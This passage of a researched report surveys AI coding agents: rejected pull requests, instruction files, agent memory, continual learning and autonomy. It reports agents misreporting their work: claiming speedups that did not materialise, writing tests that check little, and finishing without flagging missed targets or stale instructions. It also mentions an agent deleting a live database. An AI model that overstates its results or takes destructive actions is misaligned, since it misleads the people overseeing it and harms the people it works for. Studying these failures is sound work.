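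The researchers highlight seven reasons that occurred only among agents, such as a change being too large to review. But they read 545 pull requests from agents and only 109 from people, so a rare reason could easily be missing from the human group by chance. Excessive size accounted for eight of the agent cases. If it were just as common among people, a sample of 109 would still contain no case about 20% of the time.

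Only two of the 545 were rejected because the agent couldn't reach information it needed, such as private data or another repository. Missing context probably matters more often than that. An agent may also lack knowledge of the project when it builds a feature the maintainers don't want or repeats work under way elsewhere, which are mistakes human contributors make too. A reviewer would record these cases as "unwanted" or "duplicate" rather than as missing context.

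Studies disagree widely about how often the code itself was at fault. Peralta and colleagues found clear failures by the agent, such as failing tests, in 36% of 353 rejections. Another 31% had causes like duplication or inactivity, and the rest were unexplained. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) attributes 22% of 600 rejections to the code and 38% to reviewers abandoning the pull request. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) attributes 4.4% of 92 rejections of Claude Code's work to technical reasons. The studies use different definitions, but none traces most rejections to a visible fault in the code. The rest of the code wasn't necessarily good, because many rejections came with no reason.

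### After the merge

Merged code may also fall short of what its author promised. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged changes that agents claimed would make a program faster. Only 18 delivered the claimed gain, and nine brought no significant improvement or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code.

Tests written by agents often check little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) analysed 86,156 changes that agents made to test files and found weak checks or none in 80% of them. It classified the changes by the form of the code, so some of that 80% may belong to tests whose checks are elsewhere in the file. Still, a pull request with new tests may look better verified than it is.

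Maintainers seem to revert few merged changes, at least where they review carefully. The .NET team reverted three of the agent's 535 merged changes (0.6%) and 33 of 4,251 others (0.8%). But a team can also repair a flawed change instead of reverting it.

Several studies have therefore tracked individual lines of code to see how soon somebody changes them. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked 182 repositories and found that agents' lines lasted about as long as human ones but needed more bug fixes. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines from 215 repositories and repeated the comparison in 88 ways, showing how much such results depend on the method.

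Devin's code was changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories when each line counted as independent evidence. But a single later commit can change hundreds of lines. When Rahman and colleagues allowed for this, only three of the 22 comparisons still showed a difference, no more than chance would produce. Xia and Miller's finding about extra fixes also depended on how they decided which changes were fixes.

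Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more comparisons than chance would explain. That may reflect quality, but code can also last because nobody uses it or needs to change that part of the program. People made most of the changes to agents' code, whichever way the researchers counted.

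## Can written notes and project records supply the missing context?

Like the .NET team, many projects now write notes for their agents. The most common form is the instruction file, a text file in the repository that the harness adds to the context window at the start of every session. It is usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and it typically gives the commands for building and testing the project, describes the main folders and sets some rules. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a census that found agent instructions in 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories.

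Other notes differ in who writes them and when the agent reads them.

| Kind of note | Who writes it | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Developers, or a model that has explored the code | At the start of every session |
| Plan or progress log | The agent | During the job, and perhaps in later sessions |
| Decision record (what a team decided and why) | Developers | When a search or an instruction leads to it |
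| Project state kept by the harness | The agent, with reminders from the harness | Throughout the session |

For the invoice change, a one-line note saying that invoices already sent keep their totals would have given the agent the maintainer's rule along with the request. It is less clear whether such notes help in general, and results from the best experiments are less encouraging than the popularity of these files suggests.

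### A controlled test of instruction files

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compares agents on the same tasks with no instruction file, with one written by a model, and with the one written by the project's developers. Each agent produced the model-written file by exploring the repository, using the command its harness recommends for creating the file.

The four agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with a smaller GPT-5.1 model, and Qwen Code with a small open model. They attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects have no instruction files of their own, and 138 new tasks from 12 less familiar Python projects that have their own. The table compares the results for each kind of file with the results for no file.

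| Tasks | Who wrote the file | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite (300) | A model | −0.5 points | +20% |
| New tasks (138) | A model | −2 points | +23% |
| New tasks (138) | Developers | +2.4 points | Up to +19% |

Chance could easily explain all three differences in tasks solved. The gain of 2.4 points amounts to about 13 extra successes in the four agents' 552 attempts. The developers' files beat the model-written ones by about 4 points, and that difference is less likely to be due to chance. A model writing such a file can include only what it finds in the repository, which the next agent could also find, while developers can add information from outside it. That would explain the difference, though the experiment doesn't test it directly.

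The agents did follow the instruction files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. With an instruction file, they also ran more tests, opened more files and wrote more reasoning, which accounts for the higher cost. But descriptions of the folders didn't help them reach the relevant code sooner. The smaller GPT-5.1 model took longer to reach it, partly because it kept searching for the instruction file and rereading it when the text was already in its context window.

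The experiment's design leaves little for an instruction file to add. For the 138 new tasks, a model rewrote every request as a detailed specification so that no agent would fail for lack of information. The score also depends only on tests, so a rule such as "use our own logging function" can't raise it unless a test checks the logging. The experiment therefore shows that instruction files do little for an agent that already has a precise request, but it is weaker evidence about requests like the one-sentence invoice change.

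A smaller experiment with newer models had a similar result. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on up to 17 tasks from three projects, 288 runs in all. Claude solved 53.3% without the instruction file and 55.6% with it, and GPT-5.5 solved 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. With so few tasks, the experiment would have missed even a true effect of 30 percentage points almost half the time, so its results are weak evidence on their own.

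Khatri judged that no fact about the repository would have prevented two of the near misses. In one, the agent had to make a library renew login tokens before they expired, but its code renewed them only after a request had failed. In the other, the agent wrote a whole optimisation step but introduced a subtle bug.

One project's file did change how Claude worked, by warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude started the full set an average of 3.7 times per task without the warning and 2.4 times with it, and the time per task fell by about a quarter. Khatri noticed this only afterwards, in five tasks, so the result is tentative. Still, a test suite's running time is the kind of fact that an agent can't see in the code and would otherwise learn only by waiting 20 minutes for the tests to run.

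### Studies that find a benefit

*Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) reports a clear gain from instruction files improved by trial and error. A model invented ten bugs for a repository, tried to fix each one using the current file, judged its own attempts and revised the file to address its failures. After three to five rounds, the file had at most 3,000 characters. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent solved 25.5% of the tasks with no file, 28.3% with a first draft and 33.0% with the improved version.

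The agent in this experiment was much weaker than those in the other two. It ran a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in a context window that the researchers cut to 16,000 tokens. With the file, the agent more often produced a patch that the tests could evaluate, but the share of those patches that were correct stayed at about 59%. These figures imply that, without the file, it produced such a patch for fewer than half of the tasks. An agent with a strong model and a window of a million tokens should seldom fail to produce one, so the file should help it less.

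Shepard and Albrecht also describe an experiment by Lulla and colleagues in which instruction files cut an agent's running time by 28.6% and its output by 16.6%. Gloaguen and colleagues measured higher costs instead, but the two studies used different agents and tasks. Lulla and colleagues also tested only small, focused pull requests and didn't measure whether the code was correct. An instruction file could plausibly save an agent some searching in one project and cause it to run extra checks in another.

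Written notes show their largest effects when researchers score the behaviour the notes address. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment on coding standards by Mohammadi and colleagues. Agents chose the better of two ways to write something in 33% of decisions when the repository had no written standard, and in 100% when it had one that agreed with the code. When the standard prescribed the worse way, they never chose the better one.

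That fits the other results quite well. Notes strongly influence choices that the request leaves open, such as how to store amounts of money or report an error. Maintainers care about those choices even when tests don't cover them. Notes seem to help little when an agent has the right plan but makes a mistake carrying it out.

### When the file is wrong

Since agents follow instruction files, an outdated line can make them do worse than no line at all. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects to measure this. In each, the instruction file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another, for example printing messages to the screen instead of writing them to a log. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

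The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the problem in 79 of its 80 final reports but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two kinds of text reach the model. Claude Code introduces the instruction file with a notice that "these instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior", while code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority than instructions, so that a hostile sentence in a web page or file can't take control of an agent. The model therefore gives an old description in the instruction file priority over the code itself.

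They also tested a remedy by adding one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagrees with the documentation and to report each disagreement. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, and the share of runs in which the tests passed rose from 89.4% to 100%.

But the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects, and in real projects the code is often behind. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and confirmed that the code already broke 33 of them (18%) when they were written. Some of these rules describe a change in progress. One team told agents not to import MUI, a library of interface components, because the team was "actively removing it", while the code still imported it 132 times. An agent with Xu and Wu's sentence in its instructions might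 well follow those 132 examples. Ghimire and Damian suggest that such a rule should state the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change.

Plain descriptions are more reliable. In the same study of 3,346 projects, an estimated 2.2% of the folder and file names in instruction files were wrong. When code moved and left a name out of date, developers or their agents corrected it 61% of the time, mostly in the same commit, but the remaining names tended to stay wrong.

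*Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) flagged possibly outdated references in 23.0% of 356 repositories. A researcher checked 50 of the flagged references by hand and confirmed that 32 were outdated. A repository counts toward the 23.0% even if only one name among dozens is wrong.

A wrong path does less damage than a wrong rule because the agent soon finds that the folder isn't there. Mehtiyev and colleagues took three outdated lines from real projects and had agents fix bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or deleted. In 732 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, the agents fixed nearly every bug in all three conditions.

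One of the lines was a test command for pyflow, a tool that analyses Python code. The tests had moved to another folder, so the command ran none of them. Agents used it in 78 of 80 runs. They usually passed its output through a second command to shorten it, and the harness reported success because the second command worked. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its fix tested nothing. Sonnet needed about eight tool calls per task with the old line and six with the corrected one. Deleting the line didn't help, since the agent then had to work out how to run the tests.

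No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Agents acted on an outdated line in 133 runs and told the user about the problem in only 21 of them. An agent in the next session would read the same line and lose time on it again.

### Agents' own notes and repeated discoveries

Agents can also write notes for later sessions. *Your AI assistant's memory should belong to you* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, Claude Code saved notes as text files in a folder for each repository. It loaded an index of them at the start of a session and opened individual files when needed. The notes stayed on one computer by default, so a colleague's agent couldn't use them.

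*Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory* (Dolezal, 2026) shows how much agents relearn without shared notes. Dolezal works for Dosu, which sells a product that stores such notes. Dosu had Claude Code and Codex redo past pull requests for Vercel's AI SDK, a public toolkit for building AI applications, and extracted 242 facts about the repository from 107 sessions. Of these, 100 came up in only one session, 74 in several sessions on the same task, and 68 in sessions on different tasks.

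The most frequent one was about building the project. Its packages use each other's compiled files, so a programmer has to build a package's dependencies before its tests will run. Agents learned this again in 59 sessions across 40 pull requests. In one of them, Codex was adding a model's name to two packages when the tests failed because they couldn't import a third. Codex worked out that the third package was there but hadn't been compiled, then built it and went on.

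The project's AGENTS.md already listed the build command right after the installation command, and Codex had loaded that file in every session. But the file doesn't mention the error that appears when someone skips the build. Dolezal concludes that a useful note should connect the symptom with its cause. He also points out that a setup script could run the build automatically, which would be better than any note because no agent would have to remember the step.

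Dolezal's figures count how often agents learned a fact, not how much time they lost doing so. Agents couldn't see what the others had found, so some repetition was certain. Dosu also checked the notes its product had saved from earlier sessions and found wrong file paths and a claim that the cited source didn't support. Such an error may do more harm in a shared memory than in a single session, because every later agent can read it.

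Raw logs of past sessions avoid the errors of a summary. *memory for coding agents* argues that this record is the best memory an agent could have, but that in practice "nothing ever reads it back". The logs are also long, and an agent would have to know what to search for. *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026), by the operators of one such system, warns that a progress file grows with every session and needs a policy for removing old entries.

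### StateHarness

StateHarness, the system by Zou and colleagues, makes note-taking part of the harness instead of leaving it to the agent's initiative. It adds four files to Claude Code, and the agent writes in all of them as it works:

- The task state gives the original problem, the computing environment and, in at most 200 characters, what the agent is working on and what it suspects.
- The event log lists findings, edits, test results and decisions, with the reasons for them.
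- The relation notes record which other code, tests and documents depend on something the agent has changed.
- The procedure guidance records methods that have failed. After a second failure for the same reason, the agent must check the method's output before relying on it, and after a third it should avoid the method.

The harness assembles a short working brief from these files, with the current focus, recent events and any warnings. It copies the agent's words by fixed rules, so no model summarises the session or decides what to leave out. The harness reminds the agent to update its notes after three edits or three test runs, and sends the brief if the agent hasn't looked at it for 25 tool calls.

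The harness also searches for code, tests and documentation that might be affected before the agent deletes a file or changes how other code must call a function. If the agent seems stuck, such as when it reads the same file three times, a separate session can go through the full event log and return up to three suggestions.

Zou and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case. An agent changes a settings-loading function so that its callers must also specify a text encoding. The harness finds two callers, a web service and a command-line program. The agent updates the service, notes that the command-line program still needs checking and moves on. After more edits, that note drops out of the brief. Later the agent keeps rereading the settings code, which triggers the separate session. That session finds the old entry in the log and puts the command-line program back in the brief.

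The researchers compared StateHarness with ordinary Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 5 for both. In two of the three tests, they also ran LongHorizon-Harness, in which one agent plans, others do the work and another audits it. The tests included RefactorBench, which consists of chains of code reorganisations, and ChainSWE, which consists of related bugs in the same repository.

| Test | Measure | Claude Code | StateHarness | LongHorizon-Harness |
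|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefactorBench | Chains completed | 29.4% | 35.3% | – |
| RefactorBench | Checks on related imports, calls and documents | 87.0% | 95.4% | – |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench (5 tasks) | Average credit | 0.427 | 0.576 | 0.525 |
| ChainSWE | Bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| ChainSWE | Regressions | 16 | 23 | 47 |

The gains in completed work are small in absolute terms. The percentages correspond to six of 17 chains instead of five, and 45 of 114 bugs instead of 40. StateHarness also caused more regressions than ordinary Claude Code and took 28% to 38% longer on the two tests with reported average times.

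Zou and colleagues tested only the complete system, so it is unclear which part of StateHarness produces the gain. The improvement in related imports and documents could come from the notes, the automatic search or the instruction to review everything before finishing. Although the search looks for callers, the agent was no better at updating function calls with StateHarness than without it (93.3% in both cases).

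One of their case studies has the same ambiguity. Both agents made a broad change to sqlglot, a program that translates between database languages. Claude Code ran the tests for the reported bug and stopped when they passed, but its change had broken ten other tests. The agent with StateHarness ran more tests, noticed that one had stopped passing and narrowed its change. Its notes recorded that related tests had passed earlier, but it had also been told to rerun the tests for every file it modified. That instruction alone might have been enough for it to catch the problem.

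In another case, the agent measured a result that missed its target, wrote this down and finished without trying to correct it.

StateHarness also starts every task with empty records. It is meant to stop an agent from losing what it has learned during a task, and the experiments don't test whether notes from one task help with the next.

### EvoX Genesis

*Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoX Genesis, a system built to carry work from one agent to the next. Each agent works only briefly and remembers nothing from earlier sessions, so everything that needs to last is kept in the repository.

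In each run, called an episode, an agent starts from the latest accepted version of the project and is responsible for one folder. The harness gives it the CONTEXT.md files along the path to that folder, which state what each part of the project must provide to the others. The agent can hand parts of its job to other agents in subfolders. Each agent works on a separate copy, and the agent that assigned the job reviews the result and runs the tests. If the reviewing agent accepts the change, later episodes start from the updated code, tests and notes, but not the conversation, which is discarded.

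In the largest case study, agents wrote a compiler for the C programming language, starting from an almost empty repository. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the work took 1,019 recorded episodes over 123 hours and cost $44.38 in model fees. The compiler has about 220,000 lines of Rust code and passed all 220 cases in one standard set of tests. Of 100 randomly generated programs, 61 compiled and ran correctly at first, and 93 did after repairs. The other seven also took too long with an established compiler. All 93 still passed after a later revision.

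Two more case studies started from existing work. In one, agents running GLM 5.2 began a compiler, and DeepSeek agents then took it over and extended it without access to the earlier conversations. In the other, agents rewrote 13 parts of MESA, a program for simulating stars, from Fortran into Rust. The Rust version's results matched the original's almost exactly in six sample calculations.

The fourth project, a program for drawing 3D graphics in a web browser, passed 2,017 of 2,019 pages in the official tests. Along the way, one set of changes fixed 39 failing pages but broke five that had worked. The program did much worse on complete scenes. Only 16 of 38 made with one popular graphics library looked close enough to the reference images.

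These projects show that agents without memory can build and extend a large program when they inherit working code and thorough tests. They don't show how much the CONTEXT.md notes contributed, because there was no version of the system without them to compare. Each project also ran only once. Huang and colleagues plan an experiment that keeps the code fixed and changes only the notes, which would isolate the notes' effect.

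An important advantage of these projects was that the agents could check what each program should do. The C language has a published standard, the graphics program had an official set of tests, and the agents could compare their version of MESA with the original. The billing program has no similar reference for finding out which customers add up the printed lines.

### What people don't write down

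Length is a fairly minor problem for instruction files. The developers' files that Gloaguen and colleagues tested averaged 641 words, perhaps a thousandth of the largest current context windows. Files tend to grow, though, because people add lines more readily than they remove them. Ghimire and Damian also cite a finding that agents follow instructions less closely as a session goes on.

The content of the notes matters more. In the census that Ghimire and Damian cite, 74% of the instructions gave no reason. An agent can obey "invoices already sent keep their totals", but without the reason it may not apply the rule to refunds, which it should also cover. Decision records would supply the reasons, but few open-source projects keep such records. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends maintaining instructions more like settings, each with an owner, a reason and an event that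 prompts a review.

Somebody also has to realise that a fact is worth writing down. Ines had no reason to record her phone call three years ago, because the problem was solved and no agent was working on the code. In a survey that Ghimire and Damian cite, developers said they changed their rules mainly to correct an AI's mistakes. Someone at the billing company would probably add a line about the wholesaler to the instruction file soon after the wholesaler's program had rejected the first invoices.

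## Can a model learn a project as an employee does?

An employee of the billing company who had dealt with the wholesaler's complaint might remember it without a line in an instruction file. A year later, they might hesitate before changing the layout of a delivery note, having learned that some customers feed the company's documents into their own programs. A model's weights don't change between releases, so it doesn't gain this instinct from working at the company. It lacks what researchers call continual learning, the ability to improve through experience over many tasks without losing earlier abilities.

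### The argument over learning on the job

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel called continual learning "a huge bottleneck". He had spent over a hundred hours building tools from language models for his show. He rated the models "5/10" at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts and said they never improved. He argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements with practice. He compared writing instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil notes on what went wrong. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar jobs as easily as people do.

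Patel's argument is weaker for software than for the saxophone. He expects written summaries of experience to be most fragile in fields less tied to text than software engineering. But he found that Claude Code often undid an improvement he had worked out with it, because the summary made at compaction left out the reason for the change.

Some prominent researchers have made similar complaints. In an October 2025 interview excerpted by the programmer Simon Willison, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that an agent should be like an employee or intern, and that current agents couldn't do that job. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, told Patel a month later that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

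Others think learning on the job is unnecessary or will come sooner. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had argued on Patel's show that, even if AI stopped advancing, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. That may work for skills that many companies need, but a model developer can't collect one company's private rules in advance.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in a comment on Patel's essay that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thinks reinforcement learning, which shifts a model's weights towards behaviour that earned a high score, could do much the same. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he considers these to be differences of degree. He also thinks making better use of the context window could be easier. In his view,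 coding agents in mid-2025 were held back mostly by other weaknesses.

Another reply came from someone who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and who gave even odds that by the end of 2028 models would learn flexibly during use. In the scenario, developers first train the model further every week and later every day, partly on data from real work, and find a more elegant method during 2027.

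In December 2025, Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that AI companies would release something they would call continual learning in 2026. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

### A changed project or a changed agent?

A project can improve while the agents working on it stay the same. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 methods, treats changes to the project and changes to the agent as separate. If an agent moves all the rounding into one function, the next agent starts with better code but works the same way as before. The agent has improved only if the system keeps something from the experience, uses it later and does better work as a result. The 220,000-line compiler from EvoX Genesis is therefore not evidence that the agents got better at writing compilers. An instruction file is harder to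 classify because it is part of the repository and also affects how the agent works.

A system can keep what it learns in three places. The first is stored state, such as notes, saved procedures and small tools. At the billing company, this could be a note to look for old review comments about rounding. The second is the harness, which could run that search before every edit to the invoice code. The third is the weights, which further training could change so that the model tends to search without a reminder.

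| Where the experience goes | Methods in the survey | Example | Result on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored state | 51 | MemCoder, which builds a memory from a project's recorded changes | 68.4% to 77.8% |
| Harness | 43 | HarnessFix, which repairs the harness after studying failed runs | 45.3% to 57.3% (part of the test) |
| Weights | 14 | Agent-RLVR, which trains on guided second attempts at failed tasks | 9.4% to 22.4% |

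The examples used different models and budgets, so their gains can't be compared. Lessons further down the table can influence more of the agent's decisions but are harder to trace and undo. False lessons are also a danger. In one experiment that Zhou and colleagues cite, 15 of 60 runs produced permanent harness rules based on failures that had never happened.

### The same agent with and without its experience

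*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents gain from stored experience. It tested personal assistants, agents that handle a user's files, preferences and routine jobs, on 204 tasks across 26 scenarios. Every task started in a new session. In most scenarios, an early task taught the agent a preference, procedure or correction, and a later task depended on it without repeating it. The researchers ran the later tasks with and without access to what the agent had saved, keeping the model, prompt, tools and scoring the same.

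In the Hermes harness, all seven models scored higher with their experience than without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gain ranged from 0.13 for MiniMax-M2.7 to 0.24 for GPT-5.4, which rose from 0.51 to 0.75.

| What the later task required | Range of gains | Average of the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact or preference | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Using a corrected fact or rule instead of the old one | 0.12 to 0.36 | 0.26 |
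| Repeating a procedure with several steps | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Consulting stored records at the right moment | 0.05 to 0.11 | 0.08 |

The largest gains came from facts that an agent without the records had no good way of knowing. Stored state should therefore work well for something like the wholesaler's rule. The gain was only a third as large for repeating a procedure, which is closer to improving with practice. But the scenarios are artificial, and few resemble work on a large codebase.

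The gain also depended on the harness. With MiniMax-M2.7, three existing harnesses gained 0.12 or 0.13, but a fourth, Agent-Zero, scored 0.08 lower with its experience than without it. Its score for recalling facts fell by 0.27. In Hermes runs with small or uneven gains, Xue and colleagues found that some agents made a plan before checking their records, and that some corrected facts were stored alongside the outdated ones.

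In *LifelongAgentBench*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler kind of memory. They put records of the agent's most recent successes directly into its context window and varied how many they included. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by some of the models, all of which are now old.

| Model and type of task | No records | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, databases | 19 | 41 | 73 | 75 | 78 |
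| Llama-3.1-8B, operating system | 43 | 46 | 50 | 50 | 44 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, databases | 81 | 83 | 86 | 88 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, databases | 82 | 77 | 71 | 72 | Ran out of memory |

The records may have taught the smaller Llama little more than how to format its answers, even though its score rose from 19% to 78%. Breaking the required format was one of the common failures, and Qwen2.5-7B, a model of about the same size, solved 74% of the database tasks without any records. Qwen2.5-32B, which was already good at these tasks, got worse with them.

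Experience from one task can harm another. One explanation is that an agent with a cluttered memory may retrieve records of irrelevant earlier runs, as a baseline system did in *LifeMem* (2026). Zhou and colleagues describe a similar problem with CTIM-Rover, a coding agent that did no better than its predecessor after gaining memories of past tasks, probably because some of them were distracting. In another study they cite, an agent's performance rose at first as it collected procedures, then fell. Deleting the harmful procedures recovered only part of the loss, because later procedures had inherited their errors.

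### Why a rising score doesn't prove learning

An agent's score can rise without learning if the later tasks are easier, if it gets more attempts, or if its developers have tuned it to the test. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate these causes from learning. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments in one job, and the agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one task, a team uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent compares it with the newest version, investigates a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks its security and writes a notice for customers. The later assignments draw on earlier ones, much as an employee's work does.

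The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the assignments. When it got feedback after a failure and could resubmit once, it passed 47.7%. The increase could come from the feedback, the second attempt or both. It doesn't show that what the system learned in one assignment helped it with another.

The results by level don't settle this either. With feedback, the agent passed 86% of the first assignments, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of those it reached at the next four levels. Experience may explain the rise to 85% at the fourth level, but only 47 of the 120 tasks were left by then, and they were probably the ones that suited the agent best. The benchmark's creators say that measuring the value of retained knowledge would require a matched run that resets the harness before every task.

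Zhou and colleagues recommend the same kind of comparison, with equal budgets and with tasks that played no part in creating or selecting the update. For tasks that an agent either solves or fails, the gain is:

gain = share of tasks newly solved − share of tasks newly failed

If an update lets an agent solve 12 tasks out of 100 that it used to fail, but makes it fail 8 that it used to solve, the agent's score rises by 4 points. A company that relies on those 8 tasks might prefer the old version.

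A properly measured gain may also have nothing to do with knowing the project. *EET* (2026) describes a system that uses experience from earlier tasks to stop runs early. On 50 issues from repositories not in its records, the system cut the cost of running an agent from $12.70 to $9.60, and the agent solved 14% of the issues with or without it.

### Three ways to change the weights

Experience stored outside the model's weights affects its work only when the harness or the agent retrieves it at the right moment. Experience trained into the weights doesn't have to be retrieved, so it could be better suited to habits and judgement.

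The most direct way to teach a model a project is to continue training it on examples from that project's repository. *SERA* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, describes a cheap way to do this for private codebases. The method can produce training examples from any repository, even one without working tests. To study the effect of specialisation, the researchers varied the share of Django examples in the training data. Django is an imperfect stand-in for a private project because most models have already seen its code.

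Agent-RLVR gives some idea of what training on coding experience can achieve. An agent attempts software tasks and tries the failed ones again with guidance. The model then trains on the successful attempts, and on pairs of good and bad attempts so that it learns to prefer the good ones. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified more than doubled, and it had no guidance in the final test. But it went through only one round of training, and the benchmark measures general skill at repairing software rather than knowledge of one company's code.

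A second method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. A model stores its weights in large tables, and in the common technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the add-on to a table W is the product of two much thinner ones:

adapted table = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the add-on holds 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. A provider could keep one original model for all customers and a small add-on for each, and removing the add-on would restore the original exactly.

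The third method, test-time training, updates the model while it is in use. The system turns the material it is working with into a training exercise. For instance, before starting on the invoice change, it might hide parts of the billing code and train the model to fill them in. *Continual Learning Exam* points out that this contributes to continual learning only if the system keeps the useful changes afterwards.

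### Why new training can damage old abilities

Each weight contributes to many abilities, and training on one task adjusts the weight without regard to the other abilities. A model with two weights, a and b, shows the problem. It multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, then adds the results. Both weights start at 1, so the inputs (1, 1) correctly give 2. A new task requires the inputs (1, 0) to give 3. Training on the new task alone raises a to 3 and leaves b at 1, because b has no effect when the second input is 0. The new task now works, but the inputs (1, 1) give 4 instead of 2.

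Researchers described this effect, known as catastrophic forgetting, in neural networks in 1989. The small model could have handled both tasks with a set to 3 and b set to −1. Training on old and new examples together, a remedy called replay, would have found that solution. But a company that trains a downloaded model on its own code usually doesn't have the developer's original training data to mix in. Other remedies include limiting changes to important weights and adding new weights for new tasks.

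Training a model on a narrow subject can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. Shepard and Albrecht cite an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful advice on unrelated matters. In another, a model trained only to use archaic names for birds began answering other questions as though it were the 19th century. A company that trains a model on its billing code would therefore also have to check the model's behavior on tasks unrelated to billing.

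Some researchers think forgetting can be solved. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed have founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* introduced a "sleep" phase, meant to limit forgetting, in which a model takes in new facts. The post describes models already in use as "largely static".

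### One project's data and one customer's model

Even if new training did no damage, a single project offers little to learn from. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, while a million lines of code contain only about ten million tokens. Records of work are even scarcer. Even in dotnet/runtime, the agent opened only 878 pull requests in ten months. Many attempts on one project also resemble each other. Zhou and colleagues note that a successful change doesn't show which adjustment to the weights would be worth keeping. Models also need far more examples than a person, who can learn a lasting lesson from one angry customer.

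A model for each customer would also be expensive. Zhou and colleagues spread the one-off cost of an update over the number of times it is used:

cost per use = cost of creating the update ÷ number of uses + cost of running the agent once

Suppose training and testing a model on the billing code costs $5,000. Over 1,000 code changes, that adds $5 to the cost of each. If a better base model replaces the trained model after only 100 changes, that adds $50 to each, and the company has to train and test again. Notes and changes to the harness can often carry over to the new model.

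Training also makes mistakes harder to correct. An engineer can read a note about old invoices and delete it if it is wrong, but nobody can look through a model's weights for the same claim. Restoring an earlier version of the weights removes the mistake, but it also removes anything useful the model learned in the same round of training. If several customers share a model trained on their code, it could also expose one customer's private code to another. Separate models avoid this, but the provider then has to test each of them.

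These problems help explain how commercial products keep experience. Zhou and colleagues list 14 products, as of September 2026, that keep it between sessions or tasks. Eleven rely on stored state, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and three can also change how the harness works. None is documented as updating a model's weights from a user's repository. GitHub Copilot attaches a source to each fact it stores about a repository and checks the fact against the current code before using it, which would be very difficult if the knowledge were in the weights.

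Better training methods may remove some of these obstacles, but even an agent that updated its weights every night couldn't learn from an unrecorded phone call like Ines's.

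## What work can agents be left to do alone?

An agent works alone when nobody watches or corrects it between the request and the result. Agents have spent days rebuilding large programs this way, but one agent on a routine job deleted a company's live database in nine seconds. The length of a job is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can safely be left to do it alone.

### Four properties of a job

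Four other properties are more useful:

- Goal: does the request, together with whatever the agent can read, fully state what counts as a good result?
- Checking: can a test or a person find out quickly whether the result is right?
- Unwritten knowledge: how much does the job depend on things that only people at the company know?
- Reversal: if the result is wrong, can somebody restore what was there before?

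The billing company might have four jobs for an agent, and they differ in all of these ways.

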